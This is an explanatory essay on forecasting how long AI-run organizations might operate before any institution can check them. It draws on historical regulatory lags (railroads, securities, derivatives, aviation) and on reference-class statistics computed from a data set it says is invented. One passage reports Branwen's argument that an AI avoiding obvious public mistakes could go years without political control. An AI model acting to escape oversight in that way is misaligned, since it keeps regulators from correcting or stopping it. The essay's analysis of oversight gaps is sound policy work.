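# Forecasting the oversight of AI-run organizations from historical regulatory lags

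## What is being forecast, and from what

A regulatory lag is the time between a chosen starting point in the life of a new capability and a chosen regulatory response to it. American aviation had a lag of 23 years, measured from the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 to the first federal aviation law, the Air Commerce Act, in 1926. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, counts 58 years from the first telephone patent to the creation of the Federal Communications Commission. Some writers use such lags to forecast how long organizations run by artificial intelligence (AI) will operate before any institution can effectively check them.

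Policy writers use a broader term, the "pacing problem", for the way technology changes faster than the law. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, Karanai Margan attributes part of the delay to rulemakers having to assess a technology's capabilities, impacts and risks before they can write suitable rules for it. Lags can be used in a forecast because, unlike the pacing problem, they are measured in years.

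An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or other body in which AI systems make most operating decisions, regardless of who owns it or is nominally in charge. The definition depends on who makes the decisions, not on how much of the work machines do. A company in Nantong, China, has 11 human staff and 932 "digital employees", AI agents that run 634 online shops on Amazon, eBay and Temu, according to VietNamNet's *Công ty chỉ có 11 người, điều hành 932 ‘nhân viên AI’*, a September 2026 article that draws on a Chinese newspaper. The agents design products, make images, write code, answer customers and can post more than 100,000 listings a day. Software does most of the work there, but if the 11 people still choose what to sell and at what price, the firm falls outside the definition.

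A small café in Stockholm fits better. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, gave an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini model, $21,000 and told it to run the café at a profit. Mona advertised jobs, secured a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, while human baristas served customers and took instructions over Slack. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, relays an Associated Press report that in the weeks after opening in mid-April, the café took $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000, some of it on 3,000 rubber gloves. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop under another agent that was also losing money and had no customers when a visitor came in September.

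The forecast concerns AI-run organizations that are competent, large and numerous. These two shops are far from that, and mistakes like the café's surplus of gloves don't raise serious concerns about oversight. But ordinary law applied to the café from the start, since Mona had to get a permit for its outdoor tables. An organization can therefore be subject to law and still be "unchecked", which here means that no institution has the powers, staff and information to find out what the AI systems are deciding and to stop them.

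### Reference-class forecasting

The forecasting method comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who distinguished two ways of predicting how a project will turn out. With the inside view, a forecaster builds a scenario of the project's progress from its goals, resources and likely obstacles. The outside view ignores nearly all of those details and bases the prediction on how similar projects ended. Reference-class forecasting applies the outside view systematically. The forecaster starts with the distribution of outcomes in a reference class, the set of past cases treated as comparable, before considering the particulars of the new case.

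*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's own example of a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Asked how long the job would take, the members wrote down estimates of 18 to 30 months. Then one of them asked the team's curriculum expert to recall comparable teams at the same stage. The expert said, with some discomfort, that about 40 percent of those teams had given up, and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. The expert had known this all along but had still guessed like everybody else. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and its curriculum was hardly used. The 40 percent deserve attention because the question was how long the other teams had taken, and the expert could easily have answered it from the finishers alone.

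Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar, turned the idea into a routine for public works. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new project, then uses credible data to establish the distribution of outcomes in that class. The last step is to place the new project in the distribution. In practice, this means moving the planners' best guess toward the class average and widening their range of uncertainty toward the range of the class.

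Reference class forecasting was first used in practice in October 2004, for the planned Edinburgh Tram Line 2. The promoters put the base cost at £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, which gave about £320 million. The consultants Ove Arup instead looked at 46 earlier rail projects, where a budget needed an extra 40 percent for an even chance of covering the final cost and an extra 57 percent for an 80 percent chance. Those uplifts raised the tram's budget to £357 million and £400 million. The consultants thought even these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at the point of the decision to build, and the tram had not reached that stage. Comparing a case with its class at the wrong stage skews the forecast, and comparisons of regulatory lags carry the same risk.

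The method suits construction, where many finished projects are available for comparison. Flyvbjerg's data cover 46 rail projects, 34 bridges and tunnels, and 172 roads. Everyone can agree on the outcome, which is the final cost compared with the forecast, in constant prices. The forecasts also tend to be too low. Costs exceeded them by an average of 44.7 percent for rail, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 percent for roads, and the forecasts did not improve over 70 years of records. Because the error is so steady, forecasters can correct it with a simple uplift.

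Regulatory history offers much less. The cases are few, historians can reasonably disagree about which law or agency counts as the response, and it is unclear whether people tend to expect regulation too early or too late, so a forecaster has no known bias to correct for. Flyvbjerg warns that the outside view may miss outcomes that lie beyond all precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to choose when the technology is new and unfamiliar. Both warnings apply directly to AI. He expects most projects to avoid the second problem because they are new only to the people planning them and use technology that others know well, but AI-run organizations are new to everyone.

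### The argument in premises

In its short form the argument jumps from "past lags were long" to "this one will be long too". Written out, it needs more than that:

1. Organizations used many past capabilities for a long time, often decades, before lawmakers responded.
2. One consistent rule can date the start and the response in each case, so that the lags form a distribution.
3. The cases in hand fairly represent all comparable capabilities, including those that lawmakers never got round to.
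4. Before anyone knows how it turns out, the case of AI-run organizations could be any member of that class. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability.
5. Until lawmakers respond, nothing else (courts, insurers, general law, existing agencies) provides effective oversight.
6. Therefore AI-run organizations will go unchecked for a similar time.

The opening premise is that past regulatory lags were long. A reader can accept every date in those histories and still dispute this, because the length of a lag depends on which event counts as the regulatory response. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* counts 4 years before nuclear power came under regulation, but an independent safety regulator took 33. Aviation's lag is 23 years if the response is the first federal statute and 55 if it is a dedicated agency.

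Sceptics of new regulation would attack the premise about other sources of oversight. Judges can apply old, general bodies of law, such as contract, negligence and fraud, to facts that no legislator foresaw. On that view, existing law may have controlled a technology tolerably well during a long wait for a dedicated statute, and an early statute may have done harm by fixing rules before anyone understood the technology. The objection is stronger for some capabilities than for others, and weakest where the existing authorities cannot see what is happening, since a court needs a plaintiff who knows that something has happened.

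In the conclusion, "a similar time" can only mean a range, because the lags in past cases differ widely. Reporting only the average lag as the forecast discards most of the information the outside view provides.

### The 2013 notes

The clearest published version of the argument is a set of notes that Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher and essayist, wrote in June 2013 and posted on LessWrong in May 2017. Branwen wanted to know how fast Western political systems respond to new technical developments. He distinguished a regulatory delay, in which a technology is ready but has to wait for permission, from a regulatory lag, in which rules are made in reaction to a technology that is already feasible. Software, and AI in particular, was mostly unregulated, so Branwen expected it to show lags.

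Telephone and computer hacking was the longest of the three main cases. In the mid-1960s, enthusiasts discovered how to build "blue boxes", devices that made free calls by imitating the telephone network's control tones, and by 1971 Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak were selling them. The main federal statutes, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Computer Security Act, came in the mid-to-late 1980s, the first of them roughly twenty years after the first blue boxes. Serious enforcement is usually dated to Operation Sundevil in 1990, and Branwen thought prosecution was light even after that.

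High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell securities in fractions of a second, became possible in 1998 by Branwen's dating, stayed marginal until 2005, and became controversial after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. No American legislation had followed by 2013, but on June 10, 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published rules that halted trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved at least 10 percent in the previous five. These rules covered only the stocks in two large indexes and some related products, and Branwen judged that the early changes did little. Counting the rules as the regulatory response gives a completed lag of about twelve years. Branwen left the case open and made the checkable prediction that there would be no significant regulation for years to come.

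The notes date the modern driverless car from 2005, when several vehicles completed the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race organized by the Pentagon's research agency. Nevada passed the first law on driverless cars in 2011, and four more states had followed by the time of writing. The six-year gap is the shortest of the three. But Nevada passed its law at Google's urging, to open a path to testing, and the early state laws put off the hard question of who is liable for a crash. The case does not fit clearly on either side of Branwen's distinction between a lag and a delay, and it is weak evidence of how fast a legislature restrains a technology whose makers do not want to be regulated.

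Branwen found almost no research to use. Most studies of regulatory lag dealt with industries that regulators already supervised closely, where "lag" means something else. Richard Ippolito's 1979 study of car insurance, one of the few with usable figures, found that price changes took 11 months in American states without price regulation and 21 months in states with it. Those figures measure how much a regulator slows a firm down, not how long a new kind of firm goes without a regulator. Thirteen years after Branwen's search, *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* still reports no formal method of quantifying the lag and no peer-reviewed study that compares AI with historical precedents by one consistent method.

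Branwen concluded from these cases that political response is slow, "on the order of political cycles". If so, an AI takeoff, meaning a rise of AI systems from roughly human ability to far beyond it, could last five years or more without meaningful political control. Discussions of AI risk usually reserve the phrase "fast takeoff" for one too sudden for society to react to. Branwen argued that a takeoff of several years would be fast in this sense, especially if the AI avoided obvious mistakes, because legislatures often wait for a trigger such as a crash, scandal, accident or court ruling, and an AI that made no public mistakes would not provide one.

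Five years is a modest claim on this evidence, since it is shorter than any of the three lags. It works better as a lower bound than as a best estimate, and a lower bound can hold even if there are sizable errors in the three cases. But it gives no basis for choosing between six years and thirty. The notes also concern control over the development of AI itself, so applying their reasoning to AI-run organizations requires assuming that legislatures treat a new kind of company much as they treat a new technology.

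### Four difficulties

Three cases are very few, and leaving one out can move the forecast by more than three years. Branwen's lags, taken as 20, 15 and 6 years, average just under 14 years, but without hacking the average drops to 10.5. Even a historian who gathered two dozen cases would have about half as many as the rail planners had.

The 15 in that sum is also only a minimum. It counts the years from 1998 to 2013, when American legislation on high-frequency trading had still not passed, so the true lag was longer by an unknown amount. Other capabilities have no statute or agency at all, like the 40 percent of curriculum teams that gave up and so had no completion time. A collection built by working backwards from famous regulations will leave them out.

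An AI-run organization resembles each of the historical cases in some ways but doesn't fit neatly into the same category as any of them. Hacking was mostly the work of individuals breaking into other people's systems, high-frequency trading is a business practice in an already regulated market, and a driverless car is a product. Philosophers call this general difficulty the reference class problem. One reader of the 2013 notes objected that none of Branwen's examples had threatened the state itself, and that governments might act differently against something that did. This is a reason to doubt that the old lags apply unchanged, though the response could be faster or slower.

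Machine speed is a different reason to doubt forecasts based on historical lags. The flash crash wiped about a trillion dollars off the New York Stock Exchange, though most of it was then recovered. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2020) observed that trading algorithms were in theory subject to the same regulations as the human brokers who set them in motion. Exchanges still looked for ways to slow the algorithms down because of the disruption they could cause at such speed. The SEC took five weeks to respond, which was quick for a regulator but too late to help during the crash. AI-run organizations could extend this mismatch to a whole business by fitting years of ordinary corporate activity into each year of lag, which would make a lag of the usual length more dangerous. But they could also fail in public much sooner than a railroad did, which would shorten the lag by prompting lawmakers to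 act earlier.

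## Deciding when a regulatory lag starts and ends

Measuring a lag requires a start date and an end date, and most capabilities have several candidates for each. Branwen's *Regulatory lags for New Technology* gives hacking a lag of about 30 years, although the first federal statutes came only about 20 years after the first blue boxes. Counted from the blue boxes, a 30-year lag would end in the mid-1990s. The summary figure for high-frequency trading, more than five years, fits a start in 2005 better than one in 1998. Each choice is defensible, but an average of lags measured by different rules has no clear meaning.

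### Candidate dates

A historian can start the clock at any of five events:

- Invention. The date is often well documented, as with the Wright brothers' flight, but years can pass before an invention affects anyone outside a workshop.
- First commercial use. From this point an organization with customers holds the capability, so there is somebody to regulate.
- Wide use. This is close to the moment when oversight begins to matter. It needs a threshold, such as a share of the market, and old records rarely allow the same threshold in every case.
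- First documented harm. The date depends on who was keeping records. If victims don't know what happened to them, the clock starts late and the lag looks short.
- The trigger, after which lawmakers act. It usually has an exact date, but only hindsight identifies it.

The end points run from the weakest response to the strongest:

- First local law, by a city or state.
- First national statute.
- Founding of a dedicated agency.
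- Effective powers, meaning that some authority can compel a firm to hand over information and order it to change what it does.
- First enforcement, when the authority uses those powers against somebody.

With five possible start dates and five possible end dates, one capability can have 25 lags. Some are negative, because a state may pass a law decades before the event that prompts the national legislature to act.

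Because the forecast concerns organizations that no institution can effectively check, the lag ends when an agency gains effective powers. A statute that leaves the agency without them doesn't count. The start has to be an event that AI-run organizations have already reached. A few loss-making shops don't amount to wide use, which leaves invention or first commercial use, and the historical lags must start at the same event. A forecaster who applied lags measured from wide use to a capability at its first commercial use would repeat the mismatch of stages that Ove Arup's consultants warned about in Edinburgh.

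### The railroads, from 1830 to 1906

Builders began laying track for the Baltimore & Ohio in 1828, and the first American lines opened around 1830. Local oversight followed almost at once. Connecticut set up a commission in 1832 to see that one railroad kept to its charter, then closed it when the job was done. New Hampshire founded a longer-lived commission in 1844. Crafts's *State Railroad Commissions* describes such early state commissioners as officers "with very limited powers".

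The grievance that eventually led to national law was about prices. Railroads competed for long hauls but often had a monopoly on short ones, so they charged more for short trips and gave rebates to large shippers. Farmers, who shipped too little to bargain, paid the difference. An 1869 Illinois law required "just, reasonable, and uniform rates" but provided no way of deciding what those were. The history of the farmers' movement reprinted in *Kansas Wheat* calls the act "a mere encumbrance on the statute books". By 1875, states had passed stronger laws, known as the Granger laws after the farmers' organization behind many of them. The railroads sued immediately, and in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court sided with the states. Even so, the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* describes the state regulations and commissions as ineffective, incompetent and in some cases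 corrupt.

In 1886 the Supreme Court took away most of the states' authority over railroad rates. Illinois had prosecuted the Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway for charging ten cents more per hundred pounds to carry goods to New York from Gilman than from Peoria, although the trip from Peoria was 86 miles longer within the state. The Court held that a state could not regulate the rates of a journey that crossed its borders. Congress had no law regulating interstate rates either, so they were left unregulated. Members of Congress had by then introduced more than 150 railroad bills over nearly twenty years, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. One became law on February 4, 1887, and created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC).

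The Commission had five members and could demand witnesses, books and contracts, though it had to ask a federal court to compel a railroad that refused. The act required rates to be reasonable but did not expressly allow the Commission to set them. The Commission tried to set them anyway, and in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that it had no such power. A second ruling that year severely weakened the ban on charging more for a short haul than for a long one. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* reports that by the end of the 1890s the Commission did little beyond monitoring statistics and requiring notices of fees. Congress restored its authority in stages, most importantly in the Hepburn Act, which let it set maximum rates. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center dates the bill's introduction to January 24, 1906, and its entry into force to June 29.

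These dates yield very different lags:

| Start | End | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| First lines, about 1830 | Connecticut's commission, 1832 | 2 |
| First lines, about 1830 | Illinois rate law, 1869 | 39 |
| First lines, about 1830 | Interstate Commerce Act, 1887 | 57 |
| First lines, about 1830 | Hepburn Act, 1906 | 76 |
| Wabash ruling, 1886 | Interstate Commerce Act, 1887 | 1 |
| Wabash ruling, 1886 | Hepburn Act, 1906 | 20 |

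Congress can be said to have taken one year to respond or 76, depending on when the count starts. Counting one year from the Wabash ruling is more misleading, because the ruling came at the end of a twenty-year campaign and prompted Congress to act by removing an existing check. The 76-year figure is also flawed. It includes a long early period when the country had only a few short rail lines, and it leaves out what state commissions and courts did in the meantime.

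The 76-year lag also applies only to rates. In 1893 Congress required air brakes and automatic couplers on interstate trains and empowered the ICC to enforce the rule, according to Ballotpedia's *Interstate Commerce Act*, so the lag for brakes and couplers was about 63 years. If a forecaster wants the authority to be able to halt a new rate while it investigates, the lag ends with the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 and is 80 years. The forecaster therefore needs to label each row of data with the conduct that somebody wanted to curb, because "the railroads" is too broad.

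### Three phases and four cases

Splitting the total into phases preserves information that a single number hides:

lag = (capability to trigger) + (trigger to law) + (law to working enforcement)

For railroad rates, the three phases add up to 56 + 1 + 19 = 76 years. The length of the first phase depends on how soon something goes visibly wrong, the second on legislative politics, and the third on budgets, staff and courts, so machine speed might shorten one phase without affecting the others.

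The table applies the same division to three more American cases. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that two parties negotiate privately instead of trading on an exchange, and their value depends on the price of something else.

| Case | Capability in use | Trigger | National law | Working enforcement | Phases in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad rates | About 1830, first lines | 1886, Wabash ruling | 1887, Interstate Commerce Act | 1906, Hepburn Act | 56 + 1 + 19 = 76 |
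| Securities | About 1790, regular trading | 1929, stock market crash | 1933, Securities Act | 1934, Securities and Exchange Commission founded | 139 + 4 + 1 = 144 |
| Over-the-counter derivatives | 1981, currency swap between IBM and the World Bank | 2008, financial crisis | 2010, Dodd-Frank Act | 2013, first compulsory clearing | 27 + 2 + 3 = 32 |
| Aviation | 1903, Wright brothers' flight | No single event | 1926, Air Commerce Act | 1927, first federal pilot licences | 23 to the law, + 1 = 24 |

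Several entries are judgments. The modern swaps market is conventionally dated to the swap of 1981, although banks had arranged similar deals before. Compulsory clearing, which requires trades to go through a central clearing house standing between the two parties, was only one of the reforms in the Dodd-Frank Act. Aviation has no trigger because accidents accumulated over many years, and the push for a federal law came largely from the industry's own leaders, who thought the public would not trust aircraft without it. Aviation's lag is also measured from invention, while the other three are measured from use, so its 23 years would be shorter if it were measured the same way.

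The derivatives row does not show the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which Congress passed in 2000 and which placed most over-the-counter derivatives outside the reach of the agencies that might have supervised them. A researcher looking for the first national law on these derivatives would record a lag of 19 years, ending in a law that loosened control. The definition of an end point therefore has to specify whether the law tightens or loosens control.

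The date when working enforcement begins is the hardest to determine, because enforcement can later weaken. In research published on Oxford Law Blogs in 2018, which used the Ontario Securities Commission as a proxy for Canadian enforcement, enforcement increased after the 2008 financial crisis and then fell in later years. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) altogether in the mid-1990s. The simplest rule is to end the lag when an authority first has usable powers and to record later reversals separately.

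Even with those reservations, the three cases with a trigger show a pattern. The trigger came 27 to 139 years after the capability, and the law came one to four years after the trigger. The wait for something to go wrong accounts for nearly all the length of these lags and nearly all the difference between them.

### New law follows crashes

The best historical evidence for this pattern comes from finance. In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, the legal historian Stuart Banner (1997) examined some 300 years of English and American markets and found no burst of regulation that could plausibly be traced to the telegraph, the telephone, or the faster coaches and ships that preceded them. Yet traders had always been quick to buy faster information. In the winter of 1791–92, about a year after regular securities trading began in the United States, three express stagecoaches a day ran between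 New York and Philadelphia, and speculators sent agents back and forth to exploit differences in price. Securities traders were later among the first to use the telegraph and the telephone.

New regulation usually came after crashes. Prices in London fell in six periods between 1720 and the early 1770s, and Parliament considered new rules during or soon after all but the decline of 1758 to 1762. New York passed the first significant American securities law in 1792, after that year's crash, and the federal acts of the 1930s followed the crash of 1929. Banner calls this "a general trend, not an absolute rule", since some crashes led to no new regulation and some laws came without a crash.

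The explanation is political. People have distrusted speculators for as long as markets have existed, but while prices rise, too many people are making money for a restrictive law to pass. When prices fall, much of the opposition to a law disappears and some former enthusiasts become critics. On this account, demand for a law exists long before the trigger, which weakens the opposition. The railroads fit this account only partly. Demand for a federal law had also built up for years, but the trigger was a court ruling that left interstate rates without any regulator.

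Banner's study covers a single industry in two countries with closely related legal systems. A broader study, summarized by the European Corporate Governance Institute, uses a timeline of corporate scandals and regulation in 26 countries over more than 200 years, with over 2,000 scandal episodes. Scandals helped to predict later regulation, as Banner would expect, but regulation also helped to predict later scandals. An Institute for New Economic Thinking article on the research reports no evidence that the rules effectively curbed later misconduct, partly because firms moved their activities to places the rules did not reach. This is another reason to end a lag when regulators have effective powers instead of when a law passes.

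The short interval from trigger to law is less useful for forecasting than it looks, because historians identify a trigger by working backwards from the statute and so never pick a crisis that led to no law. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed under its derivatives positions, and the next major statute on derivatives was the exemption of 2000. The 26-country timeline averages about 33 episodes of scandal a year from 1970 to 2015, against fewer than 15 episodes of regulation, so a researcher can find some recent scandal before almost any law. To estimate how quickly legislatures react, someone would have to list all comparable crises and check which ones a law followed. Until then, "one to four years" describes only the crises that led to a statute, and a forecaster cannot use it to predict how long the wait will be after the next crisis or whether a law will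 come at all.

### The objection that law is already there

Some legal scholars reject the idea of a lag altogether. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, observes that people who complain of law failing to "keep up" rarely define what keeping up would be. Existing law already covers conduct that uses a new device, so killing somebody with a newly invented machine is still murder. Lawyers could already consult two treatises on railroad law by 1858, 29 years before the federal act. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, adds that describing law and technology as being in a race implies that each is at a measurable stage of progress.

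In *Does technology really outpace policy, and does it matter?*, Aspray and Doty (2023) set out 12 arguments for the view that technology outpaces policy, based on weaknesses in policymaking, mainly in the United States. They then make seven criticisms of that view, three of them at length. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) goes much further, preferring general law to new statutes for each technology, partly because such statutes tend to protect incumbents.

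Taken literally, the objection sets every lag to zero and leaves nothing to forecast. For railroad rates, it is more useful to measure the wait for a way to enforce the rule, because the rule itself was old. The 1887 act's central requirement, that charges be "just and reasonable", was traditional common-law language. Congress added published rates, annual reports, and a commission that could inquire into a railroad's business without waiting for an injured customer to sue. The act also made a railroad that lost a private suit pay the customer's lawyer, which made suing more practical when the overcharge might be ten cents per hundred pounds.

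Bennett Moses offers a way to decide what was missing in other cases. New technology can create a need for special laws, leave people uncertain how existing law applies, make existing rules cover too much or too little, or undermine the reason for having a rule. These problems can have different end points. In 1955, an English court had to decide whether a contract accepted by telex, a typed message sent over a wire, followed the rule for post or for telephone. It chose the telephone rule, which ended the uncertainty without a statute. For AI-run organizations, a court could settle whether a firm is bound by a contract that its software signed. A court is much less able to create a body of inspectors who can read a firm's decision logs, so lags from these two kinds of problem should not be averaged together.

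A researcher who accepts this form of the objection has to identify which power was missing before looking for the law that supplied it. This will shorten the lag in some famous cases and exclude others. Banner notes that governments regulated securities markets throughout their history, so the 143 years from regular American trading to the Securities Act were a wait for national rules, not a period without law. If New York's statute of 1792 counts as the response, the lag is two years.

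### Indicators for a lag in progress

Researchers can date past lags from archives, but they need observable signs to track a lag that is still running. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes some for embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body. The paper distinguishes three lags. The observational lag is the time before a deployment and its effects on work become reliably visible, the institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, and the distributive lag is the time before help reaches the affected workers or regions.

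Liu's test of a substantive response is strict enough to use elsewhere. A response counts only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment program or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Illinois's rate law of 1869 would probably fail the test, because nobody could enforce it. But because a formal review counts, and can open years before regulators have any power to intervene, lags measured by Liu's test will often be shorter than lags that end when regulators gain effective powers.

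Liu pairs the time intervals with measures of coverage, including the share of deployments that standardized reports capture. A regulator who responds within weeks to every reported deployment can still be far behind if most deployments are never reported. Liu gives the example of a warehouse company that introduces mobile robots. A review might begin if the robots' operating hours rose by more than 20 percent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10 percent. Liu describes these thresholds as illustrative and has not validated them on data. AI-run organizations would also need different thresholds, based on the share of decisions that no person approves, which employment and robot statistics do not include.

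### Three questions that can be settled

The three questions below each cover one phase of the lag in the United States. Each has a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, because a forecast that "oversight will come late" cannot turn out wrong. In the questions on harm and enforcement, an organization counts as AI-run if, over any 90 consecutive days, AI systems made more than half of its decisions on purchases, prices, contracts and staffing without a person approving them individually. An official document must establish those facts, but it need not use the term "AI-run".

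1. By December 31, 2030, will an American court, regulator or government inquiry publish a finding that an AI-run organization caused at least one death, or losses of at least $100 million to people outside it?

This question tests for a possible trigger by using a harm of a certain size, so that people can recognize a trigger without waiting for a law. Press reports and settlements without findings do not count. A "no" may mean that the harm did not happen or that nobody with authority looked for it.

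2. By December 31, 2035, will a federal statute be in force that places a duty on organizations because AI systems make all or most of their operating decisions?

The statute may use any name for such organizations. State laws, executive orders and exemptions do not count, nor do laws about AI model developers, some of which have already passed. If the lag starts with the Stockholm café's opening in April 2026, the deadline allows less than ten years. The four cases above took between 23 and 143 years from the chosen start to a national statute, so a forecaster who relied on them alone would give "no" a high probability. Asking the same question for 2050 and 2075 would show how much probability the forecaster gives to later dates.

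3. By December 31, 2040, will a federal agency have used compulsory powers to obtain records of an AI-run organization's decisions and then ordered it to stop or change one of them, with the order still in force a year later?

Waiting a year, into 2041 if necessary, excludes orders that a court quickly overturns, as the Supreme Court did with the ICC's attempts to set rates. The agency may act under any law, old or new. If the answer to this question is "yes" and the answer to the question about a statute is "no", Bennett Moses and Dickinson will have been right that existing law was enough to reach at least one such organization.

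## Working out what two dozen cases can show

Once a historian has dated every case by the same rule, a forecaster can use the lags to estimate how long a typical lag is and how long the next one will be. The first estimate is much more precise than the second. Someone who has rolled a die a thousand times knows the average roll to within about a tenth of a point, but can only say that the next roll will be between one and six.

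Which estimate transport planners need depends on how many projects they are paying for. An investor with a large portfolio can use savings on one project to cover overruns on another, so Flyvbjerg considers it reasonable for that investor to budget for the median overrun. For a stand-alone project with no other source of funds, he recommends the 80th percentile or higher. Forecasting the oversight of AI-run organizations is like budgeting for the stand-alone project, because a quick response to some other technology would not make up for a slow one here. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the second estimate, the length of the next lag.

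The calculations below use a data set of 40 capabilities, invented to illustrate the methods. Lawmakers regulated 24 of them after a mean of 28 years, and the other 16 are still unregulated after a mean of 30 years. This section uses only the 24 completed lags, and leaving out the 16 open ones makes its estimates of the lag too short.

### The median lag and the next lag

Lags cannot be negative, and a few of them are very long. A lognormal distribution has this lopsided shape: the logarithms of the lags follow a bell curve. Suppose that the 24 invented lags have a median of 19 years and that their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.9. On the scale of years, that standard deviation works as a multiplier of e^0.9, or about 2.5, so roughly two thirds of lags fall between 8 and 47 years. The long lags pull the mean above the median:

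mean = median × e^(s²/2) = 19 × e^0.405 ≈ 28 years

Either the mean or the median could count as the typical lag. In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, a review for Britain's Department for Transport, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) argue that economic appraisals should use the mean. The mean would also be the right figure for estimating total harm if every year without oversight did the same amount of harm. The median is the time by which half of the lags have ended.

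Let m be the mean of the logarithms (here ln 19, or 2.944), s their standard deviation and n the number of cases. Let t be the multiplier from Student's t-distribution that gives 95 percent coverage, which is 2.069 for 24 cases. The two intervals are:

interval for the median = exp(m ± t × s / √n)

predictive interval = exp(m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n))

For the median, the ± term is 2.069 × 0.9 / √24 = 0.380, and e^0.380 is 1.46. Dividing and multiplying 19 by 1.46 gives an interval of about 13 to 28 years. For the next case, the ± term is 2.069 × 0.9 × 1.021 = 1.90, and e^1.90 is about 6.7. The predictive interval, the range meant to contain the next lag, runs from about 3 to 127 years.

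More cases would narrow the first interval a lot and the second very little:

| Invented cases | 95% interval for the median, in years | 95% predictive interval, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 13 to 28 | 3 to 127 |
| 100 | 16 to 23 | 3 to 114 |
| 1,000 | 18 to 20 | 3 to 111 |

This is because, under the square root in the second formula, the 1 stands for the spread among individual cases and the 1/n for uncertainty about the median. With 24 cases, 1/n is only 0.04, so the spread accounts for 96 percent of the variance. Even with 1,000 cases, the forecast lag would still range from 3 to 111 years. A much narrower forecast would require knowing why some lags are longer than others.

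Even an interval this wide makes some lags unlikely. On the invented numbers, the next lag has about a 92 percent chance of exceeding Branwen's five years and about a 15 percent chance of exceeding 50 years. A forecaster who can accept being wrong one time in five could narrow the range to about 6 to 64 years.

The far ends of the interval are the least reliable, because they depend on the lognormal shape holding where there are few cases to check it. In transport, some real projects do fall at the upper end. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, class 6 percent of 63 light rail projects as outliers, with cost overruns of at least 143 percent. The Edinburgh tram's own overrun was well below that, at 52 percent in real terms. Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn against excluding outliers as freak occurrences, because they usually result from several ordinary problems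 occurring at once.

The threshold for outliers is the upper quartile plus one and a half times the distance between the quartiles. In the invented distribution, it is about 72 years, and 7 percent of lags exceed it. Two of the real lags measured earlier, 76 years for railroad rates and 144 for securities, would also be outliers. Dropping them would make the forecast look more precise, but only by excluding the long delays that worry people most.

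### The next lag without a distribution

A forecaster can avoid assuming any shape by using only the order of the cases. Imagine ranking 25 lags from shortest to longest: the 24 completed ones and the one still to come. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to take each of the 25 places. It therefore has one chance in 25 of being the shortest and one in 25 of being the longest. For n cases without ties:

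probability of falling inside the observed range = (n − 1) / (n + 1) = 23/25 = 92%

probability of falling below the shortest = 1 / (n + 1) = 1/25 = 4%

The next lag has a 4 percent chance of being longer than the longest of the 24 and the same chance of being shorter than the shortest. These figures hold whether the lags follow a lognormal distribution or a much less regular one. They agree with the earlier calculation, since the shortest and longest of 24 lags drawn from the invented distribution would typically be near 3 and 110 years.

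By the same rule, even if all three of Branwen's lags were complete, the next one would have only an even chance of falling between 6 and 20 years. A 95 percent chance that the next lag falls within the range already observed requires 39 cases.

The method does not show how far outside the range a new lag might fall. If the longest of the 24 lags were 110 years, the 4 percent chance of a longer one would cover 111 years and 500 years alike. The method also cannot show whether AI-run organizations differ from the class in a way that affects the lag. If they do, the 92 percent no longer applies, however many cases the historian has.

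### Why 24 cases may be worth only ten

Both methods treat the cases as independent, but American regulation has come in waves. *Discovering Patterns in Regulatory History* (1994) divides it into the regimes of the Progressive Era, the New Deal, the early 1970s and the paper's own time. The Dodd-Frank Act belongs to a later wave, after the 2008 financial crisis. In each wave, the same political conditions ended several lags within a few years. Congress created both the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Communications Commission in 1934, ending waits of 144 years for securities and 58 for the telephone. In the early 1970s wave, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration started in 1971 and the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1973, according to Potomac Institute's *Time Line of the Federal Regulatory Process*.

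The waves of regulation are not sharply separated. The Regulatory Review's *A Brief History of Regulation and Deregulation* describes Congress setting up agencies for trade, power, communications and commodity exchanges over the decades after 1887, and the aviation law of 1926 falls between two waves. Even with this loose clustering, cases in the same wave are not fully independent, because they share whatever made that wave early or late. If the New Deal had come ten years later, the securities and telephone lags might both have been ten years longer, at 154 and 68 years. Treating them as independent evidence counts the same accident of timing twice. The two cases are still not duplicates, because the capabilities came into use at very different times.

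Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect. Interviewing six people in one household usually reveals less about a country than interviewing six people in different towns, and the design effect expresses how much less. With m cases in each cluster and a correlation of ρ between cases in the same cluster, the formulas are:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

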